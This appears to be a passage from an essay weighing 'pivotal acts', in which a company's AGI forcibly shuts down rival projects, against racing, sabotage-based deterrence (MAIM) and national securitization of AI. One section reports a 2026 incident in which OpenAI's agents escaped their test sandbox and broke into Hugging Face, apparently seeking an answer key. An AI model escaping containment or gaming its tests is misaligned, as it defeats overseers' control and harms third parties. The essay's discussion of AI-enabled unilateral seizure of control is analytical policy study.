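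This is a good objection to the simple version of the arithmetic, which assumes that the act is worth as much after the vote as before it. If a vote took a year, and a rival had a 30% chance of destroying the world in that time, even a correct decision would have a 30% chance of coming too late. The objection is weaker against voting in advance. Governments or developers could agree now on what evidence would justify a forced shutdown, and a group that later had an AGI would only have to check whether that evidence existed.

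Defenders also object that the targets would be among the voters. The model assumes that everyone is judging the common good, but a company voting on whether to destroy its own data centres also has its own interests to consider, so its "no" is weak evidence that the shutdown would be harmful. If self-interest disqualifies the targets, however, it also disqualifies the leading group, because a forced shutdown would leave that group with the only AGI in the world.

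Two more of the model's assumptions fail here. The value of a forced shutdown depends heavily on who controls the AGI afterwards, but the model assumes it is the same whoever acts. The model also assumes that errors are independent, although laboratories whose staff trained together and read the same forums could easily make the same mistake. If their errors were perfectly correlated, a harmful shutdown would go ahead 10% of the time under any of the three voting rules. The figures of 47% and 0.13% are therefore best read as illustrations of how the curse works, not as forecasts.

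Defenders can also argue that the unilateralist's curse applies to the rival projects. Any developer can decide alone that its AGI is safe enough to switch on. If six developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging an unsafe system safe, there is again a 47% chance that at least one of them switches its system on. This is a strong argument against letting each developer decide for itself, but the leading developer is one of the six and could be the one that is wrong about its own AGI.

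Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who could have built the necessary technology, but chose not to because they thought it too dangerous, arguably deserve a vote, as do the millions of people an act would affect. Either suggestion would give a vote to many people outside the AGI companies. The paper also offers a reason to deny some parties a vote. It imagines five nations that could each alter the climate, four of which agree to abide by a majority vote. The fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result, so the others might fairly exclude it. A defender of pivotal acts could use this example to exclude reckless developers who would ignore any decision to stop. But by the same reasoning, other developers could exclude a group that planned to melt their GPUs regardless of the vote.

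## How would other developers and governments react?

A company that planned a forced shutdown would first have to build and align an AGI. That could take years, and its rivals might learn of the plan long before the AGI was ready. Critch argues that the intention does harm during those years, even if the company never gets the chance to act on it.

### Living with the plan

Some of the harm falls on the company itself. Besides the problems with recruits and loyalty already described, Critch expects other institutions to avoid working with a team so hostile to outsiders. An engineer willing to break into another company for the greater good might also leave with a copy of the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the chief executive.

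People who leave the project take their knowledge of the plan with them, which is one way the plan could set off the racing and fear that Critch predicts among rivals. The rivals would be racing partly for the chance to apply their own theories of alignment. Frightened developers take more risks with their own systems, which makes the accident that the planners fear more likely.

Critch doesn't estimate the size of these effects. One commenter objected that he had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them with those of the alternative, and guessed that aiming to act alone made success several orders of magnitude more likely, even allowing for hostile reactions, because getting all the major governments to act together is so hard. Critch answered that nobody can assess the act separately from the intention, since a project able to carry it out would alarm other people long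 beforehand. He is right that the comparison should include these reactions, and the commenter is right that somebody has to make it, but neither did so in detail.

Other defenders have tried to justify a pivotal act without a long-standing intention to carry one out. One suggested that nobody should found a company in order to perform one, but that a good person who happened to end up with a powerful enough AI should take the opportunity. Rivals would also know about this norm, so they would have to wonder whether anyone in the lead would act on it. Another defender worried that a team that had never discussed a pivotal act might rush into one at the last minute. That is a good reason for outsiders to study pivotal acts, but a weaker one for AGI companies, because their rivals can't easily tell studying from preparing.

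A company's own government might react before any competitor did. One sceptic predicted that the nearest state would seize a company as soon as it revealed an AGI. If the company made threats, it could face a police search or, depending on its location, a missile strike. The US government acted against Anthropic within days over the terms of a contract, so it would presumably respond to an open plan to sabotage other companies.

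### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz described the security dilemma. A state that arms only to feel safe frightens its neighbours, who arm in response, and everybody ends up less safe. Robert Jervis added in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending, and when nobody can tell preparations for defence from preparations for attack.

Developers planning a forced shutdown would probably create a situation in which attack has the advantage and the targets can't tell what the AGI is for. The plan works only if the AGI can overwhelm whatever defences the targets have. A system that could find and destroy every large GPU cluster could do the same to power stations or missile silos, and the targets couldn't check in advance whether its owners would keep a promise to stop at GPUs. One critic of pivotal acts predicted that developers wouldn't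 trust one another to get the act right, or to do nothing beyond it once they had the only powerful AI in the world.

The comparison with ordinary arms races is imperfect because a group planning a forced shutdown does intend to destroy its rivals' hardware. In the standard security dilemma, neighbours mistakenly fear a state that is arming but has no wish to attack them. The group's rivals could be mistaken only about how far its attack would go. Reassurance, the usual remedy for a security dilemma, would therefore have limited value. The group could promise compensation or offer to let outsiders inspect its AGI, but it couldn't truthfully promise to leave other projects alone.

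### A two-player race

*Claim*, a post by the Effective Altruism Forum user yefreitor, uses a simple game to show how a credible plan for a pivotal act could encourage racing. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to race to build AGI or hold back. The post compares a world in which the first to succeed immediately gains control over all other AI development with one in which others can continue their work. yefreitor used software for the algebra and did not check it carefully, but it is short enough to do by hand.

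Suppose each AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe, which both players value at −1. Each player values its own success at 1 and the other's success at 0, the same as if nobody built AGI. A player who races alone can expect 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2. If both hold back, each gets 0, so neither wants to race if the other won't.

If both players race and the first to succeed stops the other, only one AGI gets switched on, and each player has an even chance of having built it. Each player's expected payoff is then 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.4. If the first to succeed doesn't stop the other, both AGIs get switched on, and the chance that both are safe is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Each player's expected payoff then falls to 0.16 × 0.5 − 0.84 = −0.76.

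| | Rival holds back | Rival races, and the first success stops everyone else | Rival races, and success stops nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.76 |
| Hold back | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

If the winner doesn't shut down its rival, each player does better by holding back, whatever the other does. If the winner does force a shutdown, a player who expects the rival to race does better by racing too (a payoff of −0.4, against −0.6 for holding back), because a second competitor adds nothing to the danger and might win. Both players racing is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing course alone. Fear that the other will race is enough to keep them both racing, although both would prefer that they both stop.

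With these numbers, fear makes racing the better choice only if a player thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to race. Mutual restraint therefore survives even a fairly large chance of the other player making a mistake. A "trembling-hand" equilibrium only has to survive a small one, so *Claim* goes too far when it concludes that mutual restraint is never such an equilibrium.

The threshold depends on how much each player dislikes losing. The game assigns a rival's success the same value in both worlds, but losing to a rival who then destroys your hardware is probably worse than losing to one who leaves you alone. If a player values the worse loss at −0.5 instead of 0, racing is the better choice once the rival is more than 40% likely to race. A defender of pivotal acts could reply that good people should be equally happy for any other good person to build the first AGI. If both players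 valued each other's success at 1, neither would gain anything by racing. Another participant in the same debate was doubtful, because developers already seem to race out of a belief that someone else would build AGI first and handle it badly.

The game also provides an argument for forced shutdowns. If both developers will race anyway, the total chance of catastrophe is 60% when the first to succeed stops everyone else and 84% when it doesn't. So whether the plan makes the world safer depends on whether it changes who races, which depends on how dangerous the players think AGI is. The next table changes only the risk.

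| Chance that each AGI causes a catastrophe | First success stops everyone else | Success stops nobody |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Both race, with a total risk of 20% | Both race, with a total risk of 36% |
| 40% | Both race, with a total risk of 40% | One races, with a total risk of 40% |
| 60% | Both race, with a total risk of 60%, or both hold back | Both hold back |

The plan helps most when developers think the risk is low, because they would race with or without it. If they think the risk is 60%, the plan can only do harm, because both would otherwise have held back. Yudkowsky thinks the risk is far higher than 60%, but he also thinks that most developers badly underestimate it. If the true risk were 90% and both developers believed it was 20%, they would race with or without the plan, and a forced shutdown would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 99% to 90%. Yudkowsky's argument applies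 to developers like these, who would never hold back, while Critch's applies to developers who still might.

Unlike real developers, the players in this game choose once, at the same moment, with equal abilities and agreed odds. There are also more than two real developers, which makes restraint harder because any one of them can end it. The game assumes that the shutdown works perfectly and immediately, so the figure for catastrophe has to include anything that goes wrong during it. Neither player can attack the other's project before it succeeds, which a frightened state might do first.

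### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if one state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

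On this reasoning, other states have reason to attack even if the rival is careful. If the rival loses control of its superintelligence, everybody is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate everybody else. Other states might start by spying, then covertly degrade the rival's training runs, and later move on to open cyberattacks and bombing data centres. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, also includes strikes on the energy infrastructure that AI training needs. Beyond that, states could threaten things unrelated to AI.

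The pivotal-act argument also gives other governments a reason to stop the group that would carry out the act. Yudkowsky uses alignment to distinguish the group that must act from the projects it must stop. But to a foreign government, a rival's well-aligned AGI is one that will reliably do what the rival wants. Success at alignment would therefore remove the government's fear that the AGI will escape control, but strengthen its fear of how the rival will use it. If the group announced that it would use its AGI to shut down every other project, it would also confirm that it was seeking the monopoly that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is supposed to prevent.

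In the terms of securitization theory, a group planning a pivotal act presents rival developers as a threat to humanity that someone must stop before they finish, and rival governments can present the group as the same kind of threat to their states. Both sides can be sincere. A careful developer is especially exposed, because during the months it spends on alignment it has something worth attacking but can't yet use it.

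Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, go further and say that states could consider the pursuit of dominance through superintelligence an act of war. RAND, an American research organization, had published a critique that called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the bid for dominance fits this description and that sabotage is self-defence. Present international law does not support their position, since training an AI model is not an armed attack, but they expect norms to change as officials grasp the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

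That may be a good prediction about norms, but a defender of forced shutdowns could make the same argument. If a new danger can make bombing a foreign data centre count as self-defence, the same might be true of a company releasing a swarm of chip-melting robots. Hendrycks and Khoja would presumably reply that states are trying to preserve a balance of power, whereas the company would end it. That reply works for a state that attacks the leader and then gives up its own bid, but less well for one that uses the delay to take the lead.

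### Would sabotage hold anyone back?

Critics mostly accept that states would be alarmed but doubt that threatening sabotage would keep the peace. *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence, such as a clear red line, a way to tell when a rival has crossed it, and a credible threat to respond. MIRI published the essay in a series whose pieces represent only their authors' views.

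Hendrycks's preferred red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. The MIRI essay objects that developers approach this point in small steps, so no single step clearly justifies an attack, and that a recursion might then move too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. Even if they are right, other governments would have to know that it had begun. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states can't observe one another's progress as reliably as the proposal requires. It would be particularly hard to detect a company developing an AGI in secret to force its rivals to shut down.

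Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could demand them by threatening sabotage. The MIRI essay calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that it would need inspections to detect. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has tested the threshold. But a rival's research project may give no signal as obvious as a power grid failure.

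Opinions also differ on how much damage a saboteur could do. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the biggest data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. The MIRI essay argues that attacks would slow a project down but probably not stop it. Developers who notice damage to a model can go back to an earlier copy, and can cut the power if malicious software starts destroying hardware. Stuxnet, the computer worm that broke Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In exercises where players acted out an AI race between the United States and China, the two sides often sabotaged each other, but both kept going at a slower pace.

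*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats the main points of the RAND critique that Mazarr, its author, wrote with two colleagues. The three doubted that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Because neither would know when the critical moment had arrived, each would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia" and might start a war by mistake. They also questioned why a state would obey the threat, since giving up its AI programme would leave it about as badly off as losing the programme to sabotage. It might as well continue and hope to avoid the sabotage.

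Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat can still change how a state behaves. If rivals tie sabotage to the riskiest methods, the state has a reason to use safer ones, and protecting its data centres against attack takes resources away from research. They add that many complaints about MAIM are really about racing to superintelligence, since states would fear a rival's breakthrough whether or not anyone had named their standoff. The point about fear is fair, but it does less to show that open threats would make that fear easier to manage.

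In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney question whether one state could gain a decisive advantage. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, they argue that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Mazarr has a similar doubt, because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment offers total domination. If they are right, states have less reason to attack each other's projects, but a forced shutdown would be much harder, since it also depends on a decisive lead.

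Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, and that they prepare for the dangers that do arise by hiding, dispersing and defending their hardware. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also call for a more resilient AI industry, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Resilience would also be a sensible response to the threat of a forced shutdown. Every data centre that a government hid or defended would make a pivotal act harder, so the group attempting it would need a more capable AGI, which on Yudkowsky's own reasoning would be more dangerous and harder to align.

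Even this kind of protection can look like aggression. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their AI projects in ways rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because a state whose data centres are safe from sabotage can bid for dominance without fear. They treat Mazarr's shelter as a warning sign. This is the security dilemma again, and neither side of the argument has found a way to make a protected AI project look harmless.

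Whether states would attempt sabotage matters more to the pivotal-act argument than whether sabotage would keep the peace. Attacks that only slowed the leading developer could still use up a three-month head start. A group that expected such attacks would have to keep its AGI secret or finish its alignment work while under attack.

### Evidence from real reactions

Nobody has announced a credible plan for a forced shutdown, so any evidence about reactions is indirect. OpenAI's early history shows how developers respond to the mere possibility that a rival will control AGI. In May 2015, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first, according to emails that became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Google owned DeepMind, then the leading AGI company.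 Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI that December.

In September 2017, while the founders were arguing over who would control the company, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and "avoid an AGI dictatorship". He reminded Musk of Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one. Sutskever and his colleague Greg Brockman shared that fear, but they also worried that the structure Musk wanted could let Musk become a dictator if he chose to.

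The possibility that DeepMind would have sole control was enough to help motivate a new competitor; these people did not need evidence that DeepMind planned to shut anyone down. Within two years, the competitor's founders had the same fear about one another. This supports Critch's prediction about racing. It also suggests that rivals may fear whoever is ahead regardless of what the leader says, so an explicit plan might add less fear than Critch supposes. A few people wrote the emails during a struggle over money and power, so the emails are better evidence that such fears exist than of how common they are.

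AI companies have also given outsiders reason to worry. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI systems can help make smarter ones. A foreign official who read this could worry about how the advantage would be used, even without having heard of pivotal acts.

Governments do not yet seem to be thinking in these terms, however. According to Mazarr, most reports on official Chinese views agree that Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the most capable model. He adds that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. He warns that either side might change its mind if it saw a single clear threshold approaching. Specialists are divided. The essays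 in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) debate whether the ambiguous period before AGI or the race itself is the greater danger. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* reports that Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, who also used game theory, concluded that racing to superintelligence would make great-power war more likely.

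An accident in July 2026 provided some evidence of how officials react when one AI company's systems attack another company. During a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says they were looking for an answer key. METR (August 2026), which investigated the agents' behaviour, thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. This was not a pivotal act, because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face and they weren't trying to stop a competitor from building AGI.

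The official response to the Hugging Face breach stayed within ordinary politics. *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (Axios, September 2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation. Later that month, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026), the United States announced a channel with China for dealing with AI incidents, although the two governments had other reasons to talk. This restraint is only weak evidence of how governments would react to a forced shutdown. OpenAI and Hugging Face were both based in the United States, and OpenAI acknowledged what had happened and tried to contain it. A government whose main AI data centres had just stopped working because of a foreign company's AGI would have much more reason to be angry.

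The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible only a week later, on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Under MAIM, a state may have to choose its response in less time than that, without knowing whether it is facing a deliberate shutdown, an act of war by another government or an accident that nobody has yet noticed.

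## What changes when a national government names the threat?

A government that believed AGI was dangerous might try to stop everyone from building it, including its own companies. Or it might decide that the main danger was another country building it first, and urge its own companies to hurry. The first response would be macrosecuritization, which is securitization on behalf of humanity. The second would be national securitization, in which the referent object is one state and the threat is usually a rival state.

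Yudkowsky's argument is about humanity as a whole, but a president persuaded by it would still have to weigh it against everything else that worried the president's advisers, including China. Earlier attempts to get governments to act for humanity's sake also had to be weighed against such concerns.

### Why great powers put themselves first

Nathan Sears, a political scientist, wrote his doctoral thesis on why states so often fail to act against dangers that could destroy everyone. He called this macrosecuritization failure. It happens when someone with a reasonable claim to be heard describes a danger as an existential threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action to survive it, but states don't do enough to reduce or remove the danger.

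Of the ten cases Sears looked at, four were at least partial successes: limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, banning biological weapons, responding to warnings of nuclear winter (the global cooling that smoke from a nuclear war might cause), and protecting the ozone layer. The other six were international control of atomic energy, a complete ban on nuclear weapons, global warming, the later campaign over a climate emergency, biodiversity loss, and AI.

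The memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reprints the thesis's abstract, which explains the pattern. No world government can speak for humanity, so the great powers decide whether macrosecuritization succeeds. They face competing views of the danger, as a technology that threatens everybody or as a rival power that threatens the nation. Sears thought the outcome depended on how stable the balance of power was, which domestic groups influenced the government and what they wanted, and what leaders believed. When these factors favour the national view, fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the shared danger.

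Some of the successes Sears listed are debatable. Haydn Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, a tribute to his friend, asked whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count, since the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. This is a serious problem under Sears's own definition of failure, which depends on whether states reduced the danger and not just on whether they signed something. Belfield also suggested that Sears could have added the superpowers' agreement to limit defences against ballistic missiles.

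### The bomb and the ozone layer

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who was advising the Manhattan Project, urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb before anyone used it, so that the three countries could agree on controls before an arms race began. That September, the two leaders decided to keep the bomb secret. They also saw Bohr as a possible danger to their own countries' security, and wanted his activities investigated to make sure he wasn't leaking information to the Russians.

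The idea survived, and in March 1946 a committee working for the US State Department proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous stage of production. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June, telling the delegates they had to choose between "the quick and the dead". Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy the bombs before setting up controls. In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

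Both governments could accept that atomic war could destroy civilization and still see each other as the main threat. The Americans feared giving up their bombs and then finding that the Soviets had cheated, and the Soviets feared opening their country to inspectors while only the Americans had bombs. Each fear was reasonable on that view, and each made the shared plan impossible.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears and adds a problem of timing. Its author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, describes Truman as only half persuaded of international control, while Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognized the danger, governments had organized their defences around the bomb, and getting rid of it had become very hard. Leaders also enjoy most of the benefits of nuclear deterrence now,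 while future generations bear much of the risk. The article suggests that AI might follow the same path if the danger in any one year looks small enough to accept.

Rivalry may be only part of the explanation. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) connects the failures to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons and climate change to how people think about time, since calling something an existential threat to humanity implies that humanity's time could run out. If audiences find that hard to accept, warnings about AGI would meet resistance even in a world without great powers.

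Efforts to protect the ozone layer turned out better. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a large seasonal hole over Antarctica in 1985. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and in 1990 they agreed to stop completely by 2000. They restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and gave poorer countries money and ten extra years to comply. They also let the Soviet Union finish some factories it had already planned. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits and was working on substitutes.

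Governments could address the ozone hole without treating another country as the enemy, which fits Sears's account. But unlike CFCs, the bomb gave countries power over their rivals, and this military value could explain both why governments talked about national survival and why they refused to give up the bomb. The measures against CFCs were also close to ordinary regulation, so the ozone hole may not have been a case of securitization at all.

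AGI looks more like the bomb in military value. However, it has the advantage that nobody has it yet, whereas in 1946 the Americans would have had to surrender a weapon they already owned. Two governments that were each unsure of winning a race to AGI might both prefer to call off the race.

### *Situational Awareness*

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay about superintelligence. He predicted that the US government would take charge of building it and argued that the United States had to beat China. Gideon Futerman replied the same year, using Sears's theory. He counted 31 mentions of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". Of the essay's seven uses of "existential", three were about an "existential race" with China, and only one was clearly about AGI endangering humanity.

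Word counts are crude evidence, but Futerman also points to the scenario that Aschenbrenner says most keeps him up at night, in which China or another adversary steals the AI just before it becomes vastly more capable. In that scenario, Aschenbrenner fears the adversary rather than the AI itself.

Aschenbrenner worries about losing control of superintelligence. One of his three principles is that "we must not screw it up", and he expects a large American lead to leave time for safety work. Yudkowsky's argument likewise relies on the leader having time to align its AGI. Futerman objects that creating such a lead requires convincing officials that the country's survival depends on staying ahead, and that somebody would then have to convince the same officials to slow down. Officials who think they are in a race may also not notice when they have won. The Manhattan Project continued after the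 German bomb project had failed, and during the Cold War many Americans believed in a "missile gap" that did not exist.

Futerman also thinks Aschenbrenner's predictions undermine his dismissal of a pause. If AGI is so expensive that only a frightened government would pay for it, one way to delay it is to avoid frightening the government. This was a good point about Aschenbrenner's forecast, but private investors have since financed data centres on an enormous scale, so AGI may not need a government project.

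Futerman wrote that national securitization was dangerous by definition, because it leads to macrosecuritization failure, which Sears defines as a failure to deal with the threat. One reader objected that you can't prove facts about the world by definition. Futerman admitted that he had worded the claim badly and that Sears's definition was slippery. He needs to show that national securitization causes the failure. The ten cases differ in so many ways that they can support that claim but can't establish it.

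The same reader was coming to accept Aschenbrenner's view. Political opposition was blocking every sensible measure, and in 2024 a Republican victory looked likely, but the reader thought security officials might have enough influence with Republicans to overcome it. The reader proposed only talking to these officials, but expected that to lead more or less inevitably to a Manhattan Project for AI. Futerman answered that national security had such a poor record that pessimism about the alternatives was no reason to choose it, and that Republicans cared about other things too.

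People who talk to security officials could, however, describe AGI itself as the danger instead of China, and Futerman allows that this would make acceleration less likely. But officials whose job is to watch China may still take this as a warning about China.

### How American institutions talk about AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells provide some evidence on what officials say. They applied thirty codes to passages in their twenty-five American texts and counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. "Security" appeared most often, 1,367 times, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Militarization" appeared 575 times, "regulation" 457, "threat" 383 and "adversary" 255. The table gives some of the pairs.

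| Code | Appearances with "risk" | Appearances with "threat" |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 145 | 90 |
| Control | 106 | 14 |
| Regulation | 66 | 7 |
| Militarization | 27 | 11 |

"Risk" is about three times as common as "threat", so the raw numbers exaggerate some of the differences. Relative to how often each code is used, "risk" appears with "regulation" about three times as often as "threat" does, and "threat" appears with "security" nearly twice as often as "risk" does. Speakers who talk about risk seem to have rules in mind more often.

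The framing of AI varies considerably by institution. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, referred to China 696 times in one report. Militarization made up 10.7% of the codes assigned to that report, compared with 1.6% for Biden's executive order, and regulation made up only 3.3%, far less than in the order. In a Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security, militarization made up 43.7% of the codes. Texts from Trump's first term leaned more towards threats and Biden's more towards risks, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider the evidence for a party difference inconclusive.

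The sample can't show how often American officials treat AI as a security issue. The researchers looked for government documents that dealt explicitly with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so documents about AI in schools or farming were unlikely to be included. Their press articles came only from CNN and *The New York Times*. The contrast between a security commission and a presidential order is still informative, but one would expect a security commission to talk about adversaries.

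Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw less pessimistic policy conclusions than Futerman. They think the consequences depend less on whether a speaker wants to protect a nation or humanity than on how the speaker describes the threat and what measures follow. A state that feared AI-designed biological weapons might make its own developers limit what their models can do in biology, which would make other countries safer too. Rules to stop China from copying American models could also keep those models from terrorists. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that countries first gave up biological weapons for reasons of national security and negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention afterwards, which complicates Sears's view that the two accounts compete.

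Some writers argue that national securitization does harm when the aim is to defeat a rival, because governments then spend more, take less care and find it harder to agree, and one might attack another's data centres. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would prefer governments to manage AI through risk-based rules and gradually return it to ordinary politics. They say governments could require developers to report their test results without an emergency, since aviation and pharmaceutical companies already follow similar rules. A system in which governments registered and controlled every AI above a certain ability would probably require securitization first. They also admit that risk-based language can leave people permanently uneasy about dangers that never fully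 materialize.

### Predictions that help to come true

Anton Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, thinks that people who call national securitization inevitable are helping to bring it about. He uses "securitisation" more loosely than Wæver, to mean any transfer of decisions about AI from civilians and companies to the security services. He wrote a week after Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published their proposal for deterrence through sabotage, which assumed that security services would soon play a leading role.

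He describes a process that begins when prominent people predict that the security services will take over AI. Other organizations want to stay relevant, so they rewrite their own proposals in the language of security. Money and attention follow, and most of the advice officials receive is then about how to securitize AI rather than whether to. Each organization may be acting sensibly, but together they bring about the change they were preparing for.

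Leicht also points out who benefits. Established AI companies could use close ties with the government to keep out new competitors, and defence contractors want contracts. Safety advocates may hope that Republicans who dislike regulating AI as a commercial product will agree to make it safer if they see it as a strategic weapon. Others may say "the government will take over" only as a vivid way of saying that AI will be very important.

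Leicht argues that securitization is not inevitable. He notes that when Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in data centres for OpenAI, Trump talked almost entirely about civilian uses. Commercial competition was already keeping the United States ahead, and many of Trump's allies in the technology industry wanted the government to stay out. Leicht urges caution partly because secrecy would let officials dismiss outside experts as uninformed, and partly because securitization would be hard to reverse once companies and the Pentagon depended on it.

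The American government's interest in AI has grown since then, as its dispute with Anthropic showed. That fits Leicht's prophecy, but it equally fits the simpler explanation that AI became more useful to soldiers and spies. Telling the two apart would require evidence that officials acted because of the predictions. His argument does show that a forecast deserves extra scrutiny when the forecaster would profit if it came true, and that repeating it has effects.

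### The United States and China in 2026

American officials have already described Chinese AI as a national threat. In April 2025 a House of Representatives committee called the Chinese developer DeepSeek a "profound threat" to US security. *Beyond human control* (2025) quotes Trump's foreword to the AI policy he published that July, in which he called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a "national security imperative". Outside government, an article in Small Wars Journal (2026) described states' incentive to dominate the AI race as "not just great but existential", because any American slowdown could let China overtake the United States.

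Policy has been less consistent than these statements. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips, among the more powerful AI chips, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. A government that believed its survival depended on staying ahead would be unlikely to help its rival catch up in return for a share of the sales. Either Trump was not fully persuaded that the stakes were that high, or he thought the sales would keep China dependent on American technology.

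In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign that the United States and China would agree to control AI as they had once controlled other arms. He thought only money and physical limits were holding back the races between companies and between the superpowers. Then, on 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios and Reuters reported that the United States said both sides had agreed to that name, while Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term. *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (The Express Tribune, September 2026) reported that China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November.

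"Superintelligence" suggests a future danger that both countries might share, whereas "AI" covers everything from chatbots to trade, though the difference in names may only be diplomatic. Chinese officials would not need to get the idea of a shared danger from Washington, since *Chinese Macrosecuritization* traces China's own use of such language back to the Cold War.

An incident channel requires each side to accept that accidents can happen and that the other may not have intended them, but it doesn't require either to build less. The 1963 hotline, a teleprinter link, let Washington and Moscow communicate in a crisis while both continued to build missiles. They also signed a treaty that summer banning most nuclear tests, so talks about accidents can accompany real limits. But the September announcement is closer to the hotline than to the treaty, and it doesn't prove Ferguson wrong.

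### The national version and the pivotal-act version

| | Pivotal-act version | National version |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The first group with an aligned AGI, probably a company | A government, with companies it trusts |
| Threat | Any project that might build an unaligned AGI | A rival state that gets powerful AI first |
| Referent object | Humanity | One state, perhaps with its allies |
| Measure | A forced shutdown of every other project | Faster work at home, and export controls, secrecy or sabotage against the rival |

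Proponents of a pivotal act consider a careless laboratory in California as dangerous as one in Beijing. When the US government names the threat, it treats the Californian laboratory as an asset, and officials may protect it from regulation to avoid slowing it down.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that this is already happening in military AI, where talk of a race with China has become an excuse for lower safety standards. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who pioneered risk analysis during the nuclear arms race. Starr wanted nuclear power to cause at most about one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed, and he thought engineers should measure risks while a democratic society decided which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West also blame speculation about "existential" risk, so they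 would not expect an argument about humanity to solve the problem.

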